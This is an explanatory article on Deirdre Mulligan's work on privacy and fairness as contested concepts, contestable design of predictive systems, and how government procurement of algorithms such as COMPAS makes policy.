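# Deirdre Mulligan on contestable AI and federal AI policy

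## Who is Deirdre Mulligan, and why does she treat privacy and fairness as contested?

Deirdre K. Mulligan is an American scholar of technology law and policy and a professor in the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. She studies what happens to values such as privacy, fairness and free expression when people build them into technical systems, or neglect to. Most of her work starts from the observation that an engineer who picks a default setting or an error threshold often settles a question that a legislature would have argued over, and usually does so out of public view.

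Mulligan earned her law degree from Georgetown in 1994 and that year joined the founding staff of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington group that works on civil liberties online. She came to Berkeley in 2001. The research institute Data & Society, in its profile *Deirdre Mulligan*, lists her as the first director of the law school's Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic. She also co-organises the Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Deirdre K. Mulligan*. In the group, Berkeley researchers from different disciplines study what would make algorithmic systems fair and what keeps outsiders from understanding them. She served in the Biden White House as principal deputy US chief technology officer, and by December 2025 she sat on the California Innovation Council, which deals with AI.

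### Privacy as an argument without an end

Lawyers have been defining privacy since at least 1890, when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described it as a right to be let alone. Later writers have defined it as control over personal information, shelter from government searches, protection of the home and the body, and freedom of thought. No single definition fits every case. In a 2016 talk, Mulligan complained that this ambiguity becomes an excuse for disregarding privacy claims, even when those claims have broad appeal.

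In *Privacy Is an Essentially Contested Concept*, Mulligan, Koopman and Doty (2016) argue that disputes about privacy are part of the concept and not something to regret, because they let it change as technology and social life change. They think it is a mistake to respond by looking harder for the right definition.

The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concept" in 1956. Democracy and social justice are standard examples. People who argue about democracy accept that they are arguing about the same thing, and they may share a few clear examples. But they disagree about central cases as well as marginal ones, each side has reasonable grounds, and the argument is never settled. Two of Gallie's seven criteria for such concepts matter most here. The concept must be appraisive, meaning that to apply it is to praise, and it must be open, meaning that its meaning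 can change with circumstances. Mulligan and her co-authors find both in privacy. When computer databases arrived, people who worried about them kept the word and argued over its meaning until it covered data protection too, rather than dropping the old idea of being let alone as irrelevant.

If the debate over what privacy means won't be settled, it helps to know what each dispute is about. To that end, Mulligan and her two co-authors built an "analytic", a set of dimensions along which conceptions of privacy differ. The dimensions fall into five groups. In *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance*, Wong, Valdez and colleagues (2023) phrase these as questions: why privacy matters, who and what it protects, which actions violate it, what protects it, and how broadly it applies.

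A dispute over airport scanners shows the use of this. Wong and Mulligan (2019), in *Bringing Design to the Privacy Table*, tell the story. In 2008 the US Department of Homeland Security and the Transportation Security Administration assessed the privacy risks of whole-body imaging machines. The assessors worked from the Fair Information Practices, a common set of principles that treats privacy as a person's control over data about them. By that standard the machines did well, since they blurred faces and the system deleted the images. Many citizens, policymakers and organisations objected anyway. They minded a stranger in a closed booth looking at their naked bodies. After an expensive redesign the machines showed a generic outline of a person. Sorted under the five questions, the two positions look roughly like this:

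| Question | The government's assessment | The objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Why does privacy matter here? | People should control their data | People should not have to expose their bodies |
| Who and what does it protect? | The identity of the person in the image | The body of the person in the machine |
| What violates it? | Keeping an image or tying it to a name | An agent looking at the image |
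| What protects it? | Deletion and blurred faces | A machine that never displays the body |
| How broadly does it apply? | To the record and its later use | To the moment of the scan itself |

Neither column contains a factual error. The assessors answered their own question correctly, but it was the wrong question for most people in the queue. If somebody had asked a few dozen travellers what would count as a violation, the generic outline might have come first, saving the money.

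O'Hara (2018), in *Privacy*, calls the analytic very valuable but denies that privacy fits Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept. He argues that everyone agrees justice is good but disagrees about whether a given arrangement is just, whereas people mostly agree on whether they have privacy but disagree about whether they want it. Suppose a Scandinavian country publishes everyone's tax returns except those of a few well-connected people. Publishing theirs as well or publishing nobody's would be equally good remedies, but no one would propose to remedy unequal justice by treating everybody unjustly. O'Hara also doubts that databases transformed the concept of privacy. Being let alone is still a kind of privacy, so on his account data protection was simply added to the existing kinds.

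The tax example weakens Mulligan and her co-authors' claim that privacy is always valued. But the scanner dispute does not fit O'Hara's pattern, because both sides wanted privacy and disagreed about whether a blurred, soon-deleted image provided it. Privacy disputes seem to include both kinds. The analytic is usable either way, because one can sort a dispute under its five questions without holding any view about Gallie.

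The law professor Daniel Solove reaches a similar pluralism with a different argument. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance to argue that the things called "privacy" overlap, as relatives' features do, without sharing a common core, and he catalogues privacy harms one by one. O'Hara replies that family resemblance explains how people can agree in using a word they cannot define, whereas the problem with privacy was supposed to be that they do not agree. Solove (2026) still defends his taxonomy, now against the legal scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo, and warns that the choice of approach often affects whether privacy gets any protection at all.

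### What companies do with an unsettled concept

Companies have to ship products without waiting for philosophers to settle questions that can stay open for decades. Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor at Berkeley, studied how large firms manage this and published the results as *Privacy on the Ground* in 2015. The University of California research institute CITRIS, in its profile *Deirdre Mulligan*, describes the book as a study of large corporations in five countries. The countries were the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom.

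Much of the evidence came from the people who run corporate privacy programmes. In Bamberger and Mulligan's account, a good chief privacy officer works between the firm and the outside world, turning the vague and shifting privacy expectations of regulators, advocates, customers and rival firms into company strategy and practice. This requires access to senior management and the board. Officers told the two researchers that the job required "looking around corners", which meant anticipating how a new product might offend before anyone had written a rule about it. Wong, Mulligan and colleagues (2017) later took up the phrase in *Eliciting Values Reflections by Engaging Privacy Futures Using Design Workbooks*. A data protection checklist is little use for this kind of anticipation because it can include only objections that somebody already knows about.

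A natural worry is that such programmes are for show and don't affect what the firm sells. Interviews with privacy officers are weak evidence against this, since few people would say their own job has no effect. The emphasis on rank and access partly answers the worry, because an officer who reaches the board at least has a chance to change a product, unlike one who fills in forms after the engineers have finished. But seniority is not enough, since the scanner assessment was a serious exercise by a powerful department and still missed what people cared about.

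### Fairness and the COMPAS dispute

Fairness adds another difficulty because several professions use the word as a technical term with different meanings. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) compared these uses and built a second analytic modeled on the first.

American lawyers mostly approach fairness through discrimination and procedure. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender turns someone down for being unmarried. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that harms a protected group more than others without a good enough business reason. A lender that relies on ZIP codes may do this, since some ethnic groups are concentrated in particular areas. Due process means that people facing a decision should be able to see the data and logic behind it, and to correct or challenge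 them.

Philosophers ask what makes rules and outcomes fair. John Rawls held that fair rules are the ones people would choose without knowing what place in society they would occupy. Luck egalitarians want outcomes to follow from people's responsible choices rather than from circumstances beyond their control. Elizabeth Anderson replies that the aim should be to end oppression rather than to even out luck. Social scientists study how opportunities come to be distributed. Many regard race as something that institutions and classifications produce, so they distrust any method that treats it as a single variable to be deleted or held constant.

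Computer scientists need a definition of fairness they can calculate. One candidate is demographic parity, which requires a system to accept the same share of each group. Mulligan and her co-authors imagine a model that accepts 80% of men on their merits and achieves parity by accepting 80% of women at random. Other criteria compare error rates or the reliability of predictions across groups. She and her co-authors advise reading each formula as a guard against one kind of unfairness, and never as sufficient for fairness.

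These meanings of fairness came into public conflict over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, using re-arrest as a proxy for a new crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a study of its use in Broward County, Florida. The study found that among defendants who were not re-arrested within two years, black defendants had received high-risk scores at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the vendor, answered that the tool was fair because a given score corresponded to the same risk of re-arrest regardless of race.

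Both were describing the same tool, and both descriptions can be true at once. In an invented example, a tool assesses two groups of 100 people and flags some of them as likely to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flags that are right | 40 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders the tool catches | 80% | 80% |
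| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

Flagged people in both groups are equally likely to reoffend, so the flags are fair by Northpointe's definition. But among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B, which is the kind of disparity ProPublica objected to.

The gap follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and *v* the share of flags that are right. Correct flags then make up *c* × *p* of the group. Each correct flag brings with it (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, here a quarter of one. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who do not reoffend gives the rate of wrongful flagging:

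*f* = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first two factors multiply to 0.2 in both groups. The last is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so *f* is 20% in group A and 5% in group B. If the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes some mistakes, *f* must differ between them whenever *c* and *v* are equal. To equalize *f*, one could raise group B's rate to 20% by flagging 12 more harmless people, but then only half of the flags in group B would be correct. Or one could cut group A's rate to 5% and keep 80% of its flags correct, but then the tool would catch only 10 of the group's 50 reoffenders.

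Mulligan and her colleagues set out to identify what people still disagreed about after other researchers had proved results of this sort. Their fairness analytic has six groups of dimensions: theory, relationship to society, unfairness, protection, provision and context. They find a good deal of agreement on theory, since all parties could accept that fairness is meant to treat each defendant as an individual with dignity. The parties disagree about the target, meaning what fairness should deliver. Courts and vendors wanted one procedure that rates risk the same way for everyone. ProPublica and civil rights organisations looked at consequences, and at heavier policing of black neighbourhoods, which feeds into the arrest data. A defendant's concern is whether the score is right in his own case and whether he can get it corrected if it is wrong.

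The most useful dimension in this dispute may be the boundary of the system. ProPublica and Northpointe argued about the scores, but legislatures cared about the final decisions, because they had turned to risk assessment out of distrust of judges' biases. How people use the tool affects those decisions. The sociologist Angèle Christin, whose fieldwork the paper cites, found probation officers adjusting the inputs until the tool gave the score they thought a defendant deserved. What a score triggers also matters a great deal. A tool that automatically releases low-risk people and gives everyone else a proper hearing is far less dangerous than one that automatically locks up high-risk people, even if the scores are identical. And if the aim is to get defendants to turn up in court, reminder messages might achieve it without any score.

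Mulligan and her co-authors claim that a shared vocabulary gives political visibility to a county's choice between kinds of error, meaning that people can see that a technical decision is settling a political question. The vocabulary does not determine which kind of error the county should prefer, and they do not claim that it does. The evidence that it makes such choices visible is thin. They applied the analytic to COMPAS themselves, three years after the dispute, when the positions were already on record. They thought it would be most useful early in a project, and one of them hoped to try it on pilot schemes in 16 California counties. The state legislature had funded the pilots as a precursor to a law replacing money bail with risk assessment, but voters rejected that law in November 2020.

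### Design as a way of finding out

Mulligan has also written about privacy by design, the policy of building protections into a product from the start instead of punishing violations afterwards. The phrase was in use by 2000. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, set out seven principles for it, and the European Union has since written a version into its data protection law. Privacy by design draws on an older line of research called values in design, which examines how technical choices favour some moral and political values over others. Wong and Mulligan complain that lawyers and regulators have thought hard about the word "privacy" in this phrase but very little about the word "design". In their view, lawyers and regulators tend to assume that the law defines privacy and engineers then implement it.

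To see what else design could do, Wong and Mulligan reviewed 64 publications on privacy from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people and computers work together. Of these, 56% used design to solve an already defined privacy problem, and 52% used it to inform users or support their choices. Only 22% used it to explore what privacy meant to particular people, and 11% to criticise existing arrangements or imagine others. A paper could count under more than one heading. In 89%, designers worked on behalf of users or other affected people, and in 13% those people did some of the designing for themselves. The sample came largely from the top of search results, so the percentages are only a rough picture of the field, but the imbalance is large enough to matter. Using design to solve a defined problem works well when everybody knows which kind of privacy is at stake, as the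 scanner assessors thought they did.

Exploratory design can look odd to an engineer because nobody intends to build the product. In their 2017 study, Wong, Mulligan and colleagues showed graduate students bound for technology jobs a workbook of imaginary sensing devices. One was a chip from Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle* that lets parents track their child's location. The workbook also presented the chip as a way for employers to track staff around the clock, a way for two intimates to share information, and a platform for advertisers. The privacy problem changed with each use, though the hardware hardly did, and the students used the designs to talk openly about values. In a similar later study without Mulligan, Richmond Wong and his co-authors showed 14 people scenarios about home cameras, written to raise questions of privacy and surveillance. The participants also brought up physical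 safety, property rights, trust and fairness. Such interviews can turn up concerns that a requirements document would have left out, which is the method's purpose, but 14 of them cannot show how common those concerns are.

Wong and Mulligan write that choosing design over law is itself a political act, and that design can advance a political goal while hiding it. They argue that before calling for privacy or fairness "by design", policymakers should decide which values technology ought to protect and which to leave to legal or social processes, where people can debate them openly.

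## What makes an AI system contestable?

Policymakers can debate a value before a product ships only if somebody has noticed that the product affects it. Machine learning makes these effects harder to notice in advance, because many of a system's choices come from its training data and appear one case at a time, to whoever is using it. Mulligan's answer is contestability, which means that people who use a system or are subject to it can question, challenge and change its outputs and workings. In *Shaping Our Tools*, a 2020 book chapter, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan apply the idea to professionals such as doctors and lawyers who use predictive software. They call for contestable design, which lets a doctor challenge the software while using it, as well as in a later appeal.

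### Rules that nobody wrote

Older decision software, known as expert systems, ran on rules that engineers wrote down from what experts told them. A doctor who disagreed with the rule for diagnosing pneumonia could find it and object. A predictive algorithm derives its rules from past cases, so the doctor has no written rule to object to. This matters less when the algorithm predicts something that can be checked against records, such as whether a patient came back to hospital within thirty days. Diagnosing pneumonia takes medical judgement, and an algorithm that predicts it substitutes for that judgement although nobody built medical knowledge into it.

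The derived rules are also hard to read. A person can follow a short decision tree step by step, but neural networks and ensembles that combine many models can be opaque even to their designers. Users have to infer a system's reasoning by comparing its inputs and outputs. Those inferences can also become outdated, since the system may treat the same patient differently in June and in December.

### What transparency and explanation leave out

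The usual remedy is transparency, and the chapter describes three forms of it in American law. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to announce each new system of personal records, its purpose and whom it covers. The Freedom of Information Act lets people ask for documents that show how an agency decides. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected credit applicant to the main reasons for the rejection.

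Suppose a hospital had to disclose a neural network in all these ways. The doctor would know that the model existed, could request code that even its designers cannot follow, and would get some reasons for a single rating. She might still learn nothing about how the engineers cleaned the data or where they set the thresholds. Social scientists count these choices as part of transparency, but computer scientists usually pay them less attention.

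Explanation looks more promising because it is meant to produce understanding, not just access. The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed more than 200 social science articles and concluded that the explanations people give each other are causal, contrastive, selective and social. Kluttz and colleagues apply these four properties to an imaginary classifier that rates a patient's risk of breast cancer as low, medium or high.

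If the patient asks what caused her high rating, the model can at best show which factors produced the rating. Because it learned from correlations, it cannot show what is happening in her body. It is better suited to a contrastive question, such as why her rating is high rather than medium, because engineers trained it to choose among fixed alternatives. But if the model uses 500 features, listing them all would not help her understand the rating. A human doctor would select the few reasons that matter for this patient, whereas the features that affect the model's ratings may differ between patients, change over time, and interact in ways that no short list captures. The explanation then fails to serve its social purpose of passing knowledge from one party to another.

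The authors conclude from this that regulators should replace calls for explainability with rules that drive contestable design. "Replace" is too strong, because a doctor who doesn't know why the model output "high" can only disagree with it blindly, and the chapter itself lists LIME, a program that explains individual predictions, among its promising tools. The argument works better against systems that stop at explanation, where the doctor can read the reasons but can't do anything with them.

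### Challenge during use

In a contestable system, a doctor can object as part of her ordinary work, and her objections help improve the system. She might see that a high rating depends on a measurement that her clinic's old scanner gets wrong, change the value, see how the rating changes, and record why she disagrees. This teaches her something about how the model arrives at its ratings and adds information that was missing from its data.

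Kluttz and colleagues borrow three design principles from Tad Hirsch and colleagues, who in 2017 described a machine-learning tool that evaluates psychotherapists' sessions. Hirsch's team worried that managers would use the scores crudely and harm therapists and patients.

- Release the system in phases to expert users, in settings that encourage feedback, so that accuracy improves as it spreads.
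- Make it legible, by breaking overall scores into their parts and letting users trace a prediction back to its sources.
- Watch for harm that shows only in the aggregate, by letting users ask questions and record disagreements and by having the system monitor itself.

According to the chapter, professionals should also set thresholds themselves, in the setting where they use the tool, and the thresholds should stay visible. Setting a threshold means choosing between kinds of error, as the COMPAS dispute showed.

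Some American law already takes a similar approach. Congress exempted some clinical software from medical-device approval if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In a 1981 case about a defective flight chart that drew terrain and elevation to different scales, an appeals court divided the fault between the chart's maker and the pilots, who had relied on the graphics and ignored the printed figures.

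It is less clear how to build such a system, and the chapter calls contestable design "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques to deploy". Google's What-If Tool lets people alter data and see how a model's predictions change. LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction from a complicated one. Both reveal information, but someone would still have to build the interface through which a professional could respond. The idea that a model can learn from its users has some support from an experiment the chapter cites, in which experts' knowledge of which features mattered improved predictions from small data sets.

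### Lawyers and the documents they miss

The chapter's leading example is predictive coding, though it leaves the details to other work. An earlier version, *Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2019), used software for doctors instead. In American civil litigation, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, a process called discovery, and a large company may have millions to search. Lawyers mark a sample as relevant or not, and predictive coding software learns from the marks and sorts the rest. *Who needs imagination?* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2021) cites a 2012 study by the research organisation RAND which found that such tools cut discovery costs by up to 70%. Document review is still the most expensive part of discovery, according to *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (Guruli, 2026).

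An invented case with a million documents shows what there is to contest.

| | Relevant | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Software selects | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Software rejects | 2,000 | 986,000 |

A lawyer who reads the 12,000 selected documents will find and remove the 4,000 selected by mistake. The 2,000 relevant documents in the rejected pile are much harder to find, because only about one in 494 rejected documents is relevant. A random sample of 1,000 would contain two of them on average. A contestable tool might therefore show her the documents it came closest to selecting. Perhaps she notices that engineers used a nickname for the faulty product, which her first sample did not contain. She marks those emails as relevant, the software learns the nickname, and she lowers the threshold and looks again.

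Few real lawyers seem to work like this. Lurie and Mulligan interviewed 20 American legal professionals who design, use or buy these tools, and watched 15 hours of training videos. They found little interest in how the software worked. "They're just like, oh, it's AI. It's magic", a senior partner said of colleagues. About three quarters of the market leader's main training video covered navigating the interface. Lawyers left the technical side to vendors and a new class of consultants, while corporate clients pressed for savings and sometimes chose the platform themselves.

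The lawyers checked what the software had selected, mostly to avoid handing over confidential communications with clients. They were generally unconcerned about relevant documents it had missed, because a missed document usually harms the other side, which does not know it exists. Courts rarely intervene, and in 2017 a New York judge declined to supervise how parties train their software without evidence of something like gross negligence. Another judge, Andrew Peck, had earlier praised a defendant for disclosing the documents it used to train its software, but Bauer (2018) points out that he did not require anyone else to do the same.

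These interviews raise a problem for the chapter's proposal. Lawyers already choose the training examples, can look at every prediction, and can adjust both. Few people who work with algorithms have as much access, yet the lawyers hardly used it to question anything. Lurie and Mulligan suspect that control over inputs and outputs gave the lawyers an illusion of understanding. In the proposal's defence, nobody designed these tools to be contestable, and their models were proprietary and opaque. But better design would still have to overcome the lawyers' lack of motive to question the results. In *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work*, Mulligan and Kluttz (2019) draw on interviews with lawyers and vendors to argue for putting lawyers and these systems "in deeper conversation". In the invented case, the people with a reason to look for the 2,000 missing documents are on the other side of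 the lawsuit and are not part of that conversation.

Experts' corrections can also be wrong, and a system that learns from its users will learn their errors too. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues studied experienced barristers reviewing documents for a major Irish lawsuit. They found several anomalous patterns in the barristers' behaviour that could have had a substantial effect if left uncontrolled.

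Predictive coding is also a good example of what Mulligan and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum call a handoff, the transfer of a function from one actor to another. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design* (2020), they argue that such a transfer can change a system's ethics and politics even when the function stays the same. When a law firm replaces a temporary attorney with software, the job is still to sort documents. But one lawyer told Lurie and Mulligan that he could blame a contract attorney for a mistake, and that he would take the blame himself if software made it. Responsibility has moved up the firm without anyone deciding that it should. The model helps analysts notice such shifts, which they would miss if they compared only cost and accuracy.

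### When somebody else is judged

Contestability has a second meaning in law and policy, where it usually refers to the rights of the person a decision affects. European data protection law, for example, gives people a right to contest certain decisions made entirely by machine. In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller analysed 65 submissions on a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. Submitters disagreed about what contestability was, but they treated it as protection for individuals and expected it to work much as it does for human decisions.

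Kluttz and colleagues hope that contestable design will serve these people as well as professionals. Their example makes this look easier than it is, because the psychotherapist whose sessions the software scores is both its expert user and the person being judged, whereas a patient or defendant is only being judged. Involving a professional can even make a decision harder to challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that when a human has the final say, the person affected must also find out how that human assessed the machine's recommendation.

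Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked 21 people who had rented out their homes what they would need to contest an algorithmic decision. Each received a mock letter in which their own city accused them of an illegal holiday rental, mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750 and said that it used AI to detect such rentals. The researchers based the scenario on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed as of January 2024. Participants then read a sheet describing the system's purpose, decision rules and output, roughly the three things that the chapter finds in American transparency law. The sheet included scores for the features behind the accusation, such as 3.87 for the street code and 2.5 for whether the report was anonymous.

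All 21 people first wanted to know why the city suspected them, which they couldn't learn from the scores. "Don't give me these numbers", one said. If they had broken a rule, they wanted to see the evidence. Those who knew little about AI mostly weren't interested in how the system worked, because they couldn't see how to use the information. Those who had worked on AI fairness were the ones ready to question the model and how the city had developed it. Many asked for help from an independent third party, and several thought a challenge to the system itself would work better if the people it had flagged acted together.

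They also thought it unfair for an innocent person to have to correct the machine. One participant wanted the AI "contested by the employees before they send you the letter". This is close to what Mulligan and her co-authors propose, and it gives them better support than the lawyers do. But the accusation in the study was imaginary, every participant had a university degree, and a few admitted they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview. People who receive a real letter may well ask for less.

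*Understanding contestability on the margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) is a qualitative study of how marginalised communities in India and the United States follow up and contest decisions about public services. People faced significant barriers to using the rights they had, and often relied on help from lawyers or non-profit workers. The researchers call this open-ended help "accompaniment", a term from global health, and want public systems to provide some of it, for example by doing more to prevent denials. *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface with which social counsellors can understand and challenge a system that detects welfare fraud. A counsellor has professional skill, like the chapter's doctor, but unlike the chapter's lawyers, she is there to help the person whom a mistake would hurt.

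*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks the grounds for objecting to a decision, which depend on the kind of mistake. A rejected borrower's strongest ground is evidence that the lender is wrong about her and she is a good risk. A weaker ground is that the facts on her form already warranted a loan and the model misjudged them. Weaker still is that the model misjudges some applicants very like her, which casts doubt on its decision in her case. An explanation of the model's logic may help with the weaker objections, but it won't supply evidence that the lender never collected. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that reviewers must have guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model where a decision depends on it, and that the provider should not be able to choose whether a review takes place.

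Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui (2025), in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, think that research has focused too much on system features. They want more attention paid to why people contest, whether an organisation's culture welcomes criticism, and the surrounding law. They also include the option of rejecting an AI system altogether. The discovery lawyers illustrate their point, since they had the skill and the access but worked in a profession that gave them little reason to look.

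### Experiments with explanations and corrections

When the chapter appeared, nobody had settled whether explanations help people make better decisions. The chapter cites studies in which explanations improved decisions and others in which they made them worse. Recent experiments are consistent with both results. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions on their own and with an AI system that provided explanations about fairness. The explanations made their decisions fairer, but the participants were non-experts rather than working parole officers.

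*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) examines the risk that explanations lead people to trust wrong answers. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Someone who believed every answer would have earned $1 out of a possible $2. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, or an argument for why the answer was correct. An explanation that argues persuasively for a wrong answer makes people less likely to challenge it.

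In both experiments people judged the AI's output, but under contestable design their objections should also change the system. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) comes closer. Its system, ArgEval, uses a language model to help choose medical treatments, and "globally contestable" means that a correction can change how it handles other cases as well as the current one. In one case it recommended the right dose of radiotherapy but ranked the unsuitable options wrongly. The researchers contested that single output and measured the effect on performance. Mulligan and her co-authors need this mechanism, and the experiment suggests that engineers can build it. But the researchers already knew that the ranking was wrong. A busy doctor would have to notice the error even though the recommended treatment was correct, and then decide that objecting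 was worth her time.

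## How should government decide when the technology it buys makes policy?

A doctor can challenge software while using it only if her hospital bought software that allows this. The same is true for judges, police officers and benefits staff, but the people affected by their employers' purchases cannot switch to another court, police force or benefits agency. Senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors (cited in Johnson, Silva and colleagues, *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, 2025). Mulligan and her co-author Kenneth Bamberger think that many such purchases make public policy, and that agencies should decide on them the way they decide on other policy.

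### Governance by design

Governance-by-design is the deliberate use of technology to embed values or enforce policy, in government purchasing and elsewhere. For example, copyright law forbids people to copy a film but allows exceptions, such as a short clip in a review. A studio that sells a file nobody can copy also removes those exceptions. In *Saving Governance-By-Design*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2018) argue that this way of governing has become central to policymaking, although legislatures, courts and agencies are badly equipped for it. They say that the technical fixes are too blunt and promote one value at the expense of others, that regulators lack expertise, and that decisions are made in private or come to look inevitable.

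Bamberger and Mulligan propose four principles: prioritize human and public rights, give regulators broad authority and technical expertise, keep policymaking public, and design with restraint so that later choices stay open. The principles are meant for cases like a mid-1990s US law that required telecommunications networks to give law enforcement access to certain user information. *Public Law Norms for "Governance-by-Design"* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2018) describes that law as a first experiment with "surveillance by design".

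The law does poorly when judged by the four principles. It put police access ahead of everyone's security against intruders. Officials whose job is to catch criminals have little reason to worry about that security, so a regulator with a broader mandate might have chosen differently. Congress debated the law in public, but the technical standards came largely from industry bodies, where few citizens would have thought to look. Anyone who gains control of a built-in access point can also use it. In November 2024, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests.

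The principles mostly cover who takes part in the decision and whether anyone can revise it. Congress would still have to decide how much weight to give police access, since victims of crime have rights too.

### What Wisconsin bought

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger 2019) applies the argument to government purchases of machine learning and opens with *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. Eric Loomis objected, partly on grounds of gender, that a judge had considered his COMPAS risk score at sentencing. Wisconsin replied that it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. The vendor's guide listed separate comparison groups for men and women but did not mention norming.

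The difference could matter a lot. Suppose a woman's raw score is higher than those of 40% of men but 70% of women. She looks like a medium risk compared with men and a high risk compared with women. Yet no court, including the Wisconsin Supreme Court, could establish how the tool used gender. In 2017 the US Solicitor General conceded that the use of gender in such assessments raised "a serious constitutional question". He still advised the US Supreme Court not to take the case, because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The court declined to hear it.

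Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had deliberated about the question. As far as they could tell, the state had left it to the vendor. This was not unusual. The legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programmes to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the software was supposed to address or what would count as success.

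### Five choices that make policy

Mulligan and Bamberger identify five design choices that are also policy choices: what a system optimises, which target variable it predicts, what model it uses, what data it learns from, and how staff interact with it.

Their example of optimisation is a 2002 case in which the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores that served East African Muslims from accepting food stamps. Its fraud software had flagged large purchases made minutes apart, even-dollar totals, and households that made several unusually large purchases in a month. Florangela Davila, a *Seattle Times* reporter, found ordinary explanations. Women shopped in twos and threes. Families without cars bought weeks of meat at once, sometimes a whole goat, and customers ordered meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. The software checked all shoppers for the same pattern,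 so a small group's habits looked like fraud. An agency has to decide whether to build one model for everybody or separate models for different groups, and it cannot get the answer from the data.

COMPAS supplies examples of the target variable and the training data. Its target, re-arrest, depends partly on where the police patrol. Reviewers for California's prison department, who recommended against the tool, noted that its California data left out eight groups of inmates with potentially greater needs, including people with mental health classifications. The data also relied largely on what offenders said about themselves.

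The policing software PredPol took its model from seismology. It treats crime as a steady background plus aftershocks. In a simple version, the expected rate of crime in one place at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ *k* e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the background rate and each *tᵢ* is the time of a past crime. The size of an aftershock is *k*, and ω sets how fast it fades. Using a single *k* assumes that a burglary and an assault produce the same aftershocks. Unlike earthquakes, crimes can also go unrecorded because residents are reluctant to call the police. If that happens in one district, the sum has fewer terms there and the forecast will be too low.

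The paper's example for human interaction is Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, which came with a default confidence threshold of 80%. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union found that, at that setting, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, about 5% of the total, with people who had been arrested. A disproportionate number of the errors involved African-American and Latino members. Amazon's own guide recommended a threshold of at least 99% for many police uses. A department that keeps the default has chosen a tradeoff between missed suspects and false matches, even if no one there realizes it. Office rules can also influence decisions. If a judge must justify any departure from a risk score on the record, agreeing with the score is less work and carries less political risk.

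### From a purchase to an arbitrary decision

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the federal law on how agencies make decisions, exempts contracts and agency management from this requirement, and a software purchase looks like both. Procurement law has its own elaborate procedures, but they serve aims such as price, competition and fairness between bidders. Generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result, so the people the software will score have no say.

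In 1969 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on agency procedure, recommended ending this exemption for contracts. The Department of Agriculture voluntarily waived the exemption for 42 years, then reinstated it in 2013. The Internal Revenue Service has called its predictive modelling "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback.

Mulligan and Bamberger would not require hearings on every software licence, and would leave most systems that monitor network security or manage supplies to the purchasing office. For the rest, they borrow tests from administrative law, which The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* sums up as two questions: does the choice limit the agency's later discretion, and do legal consequences follow from it?

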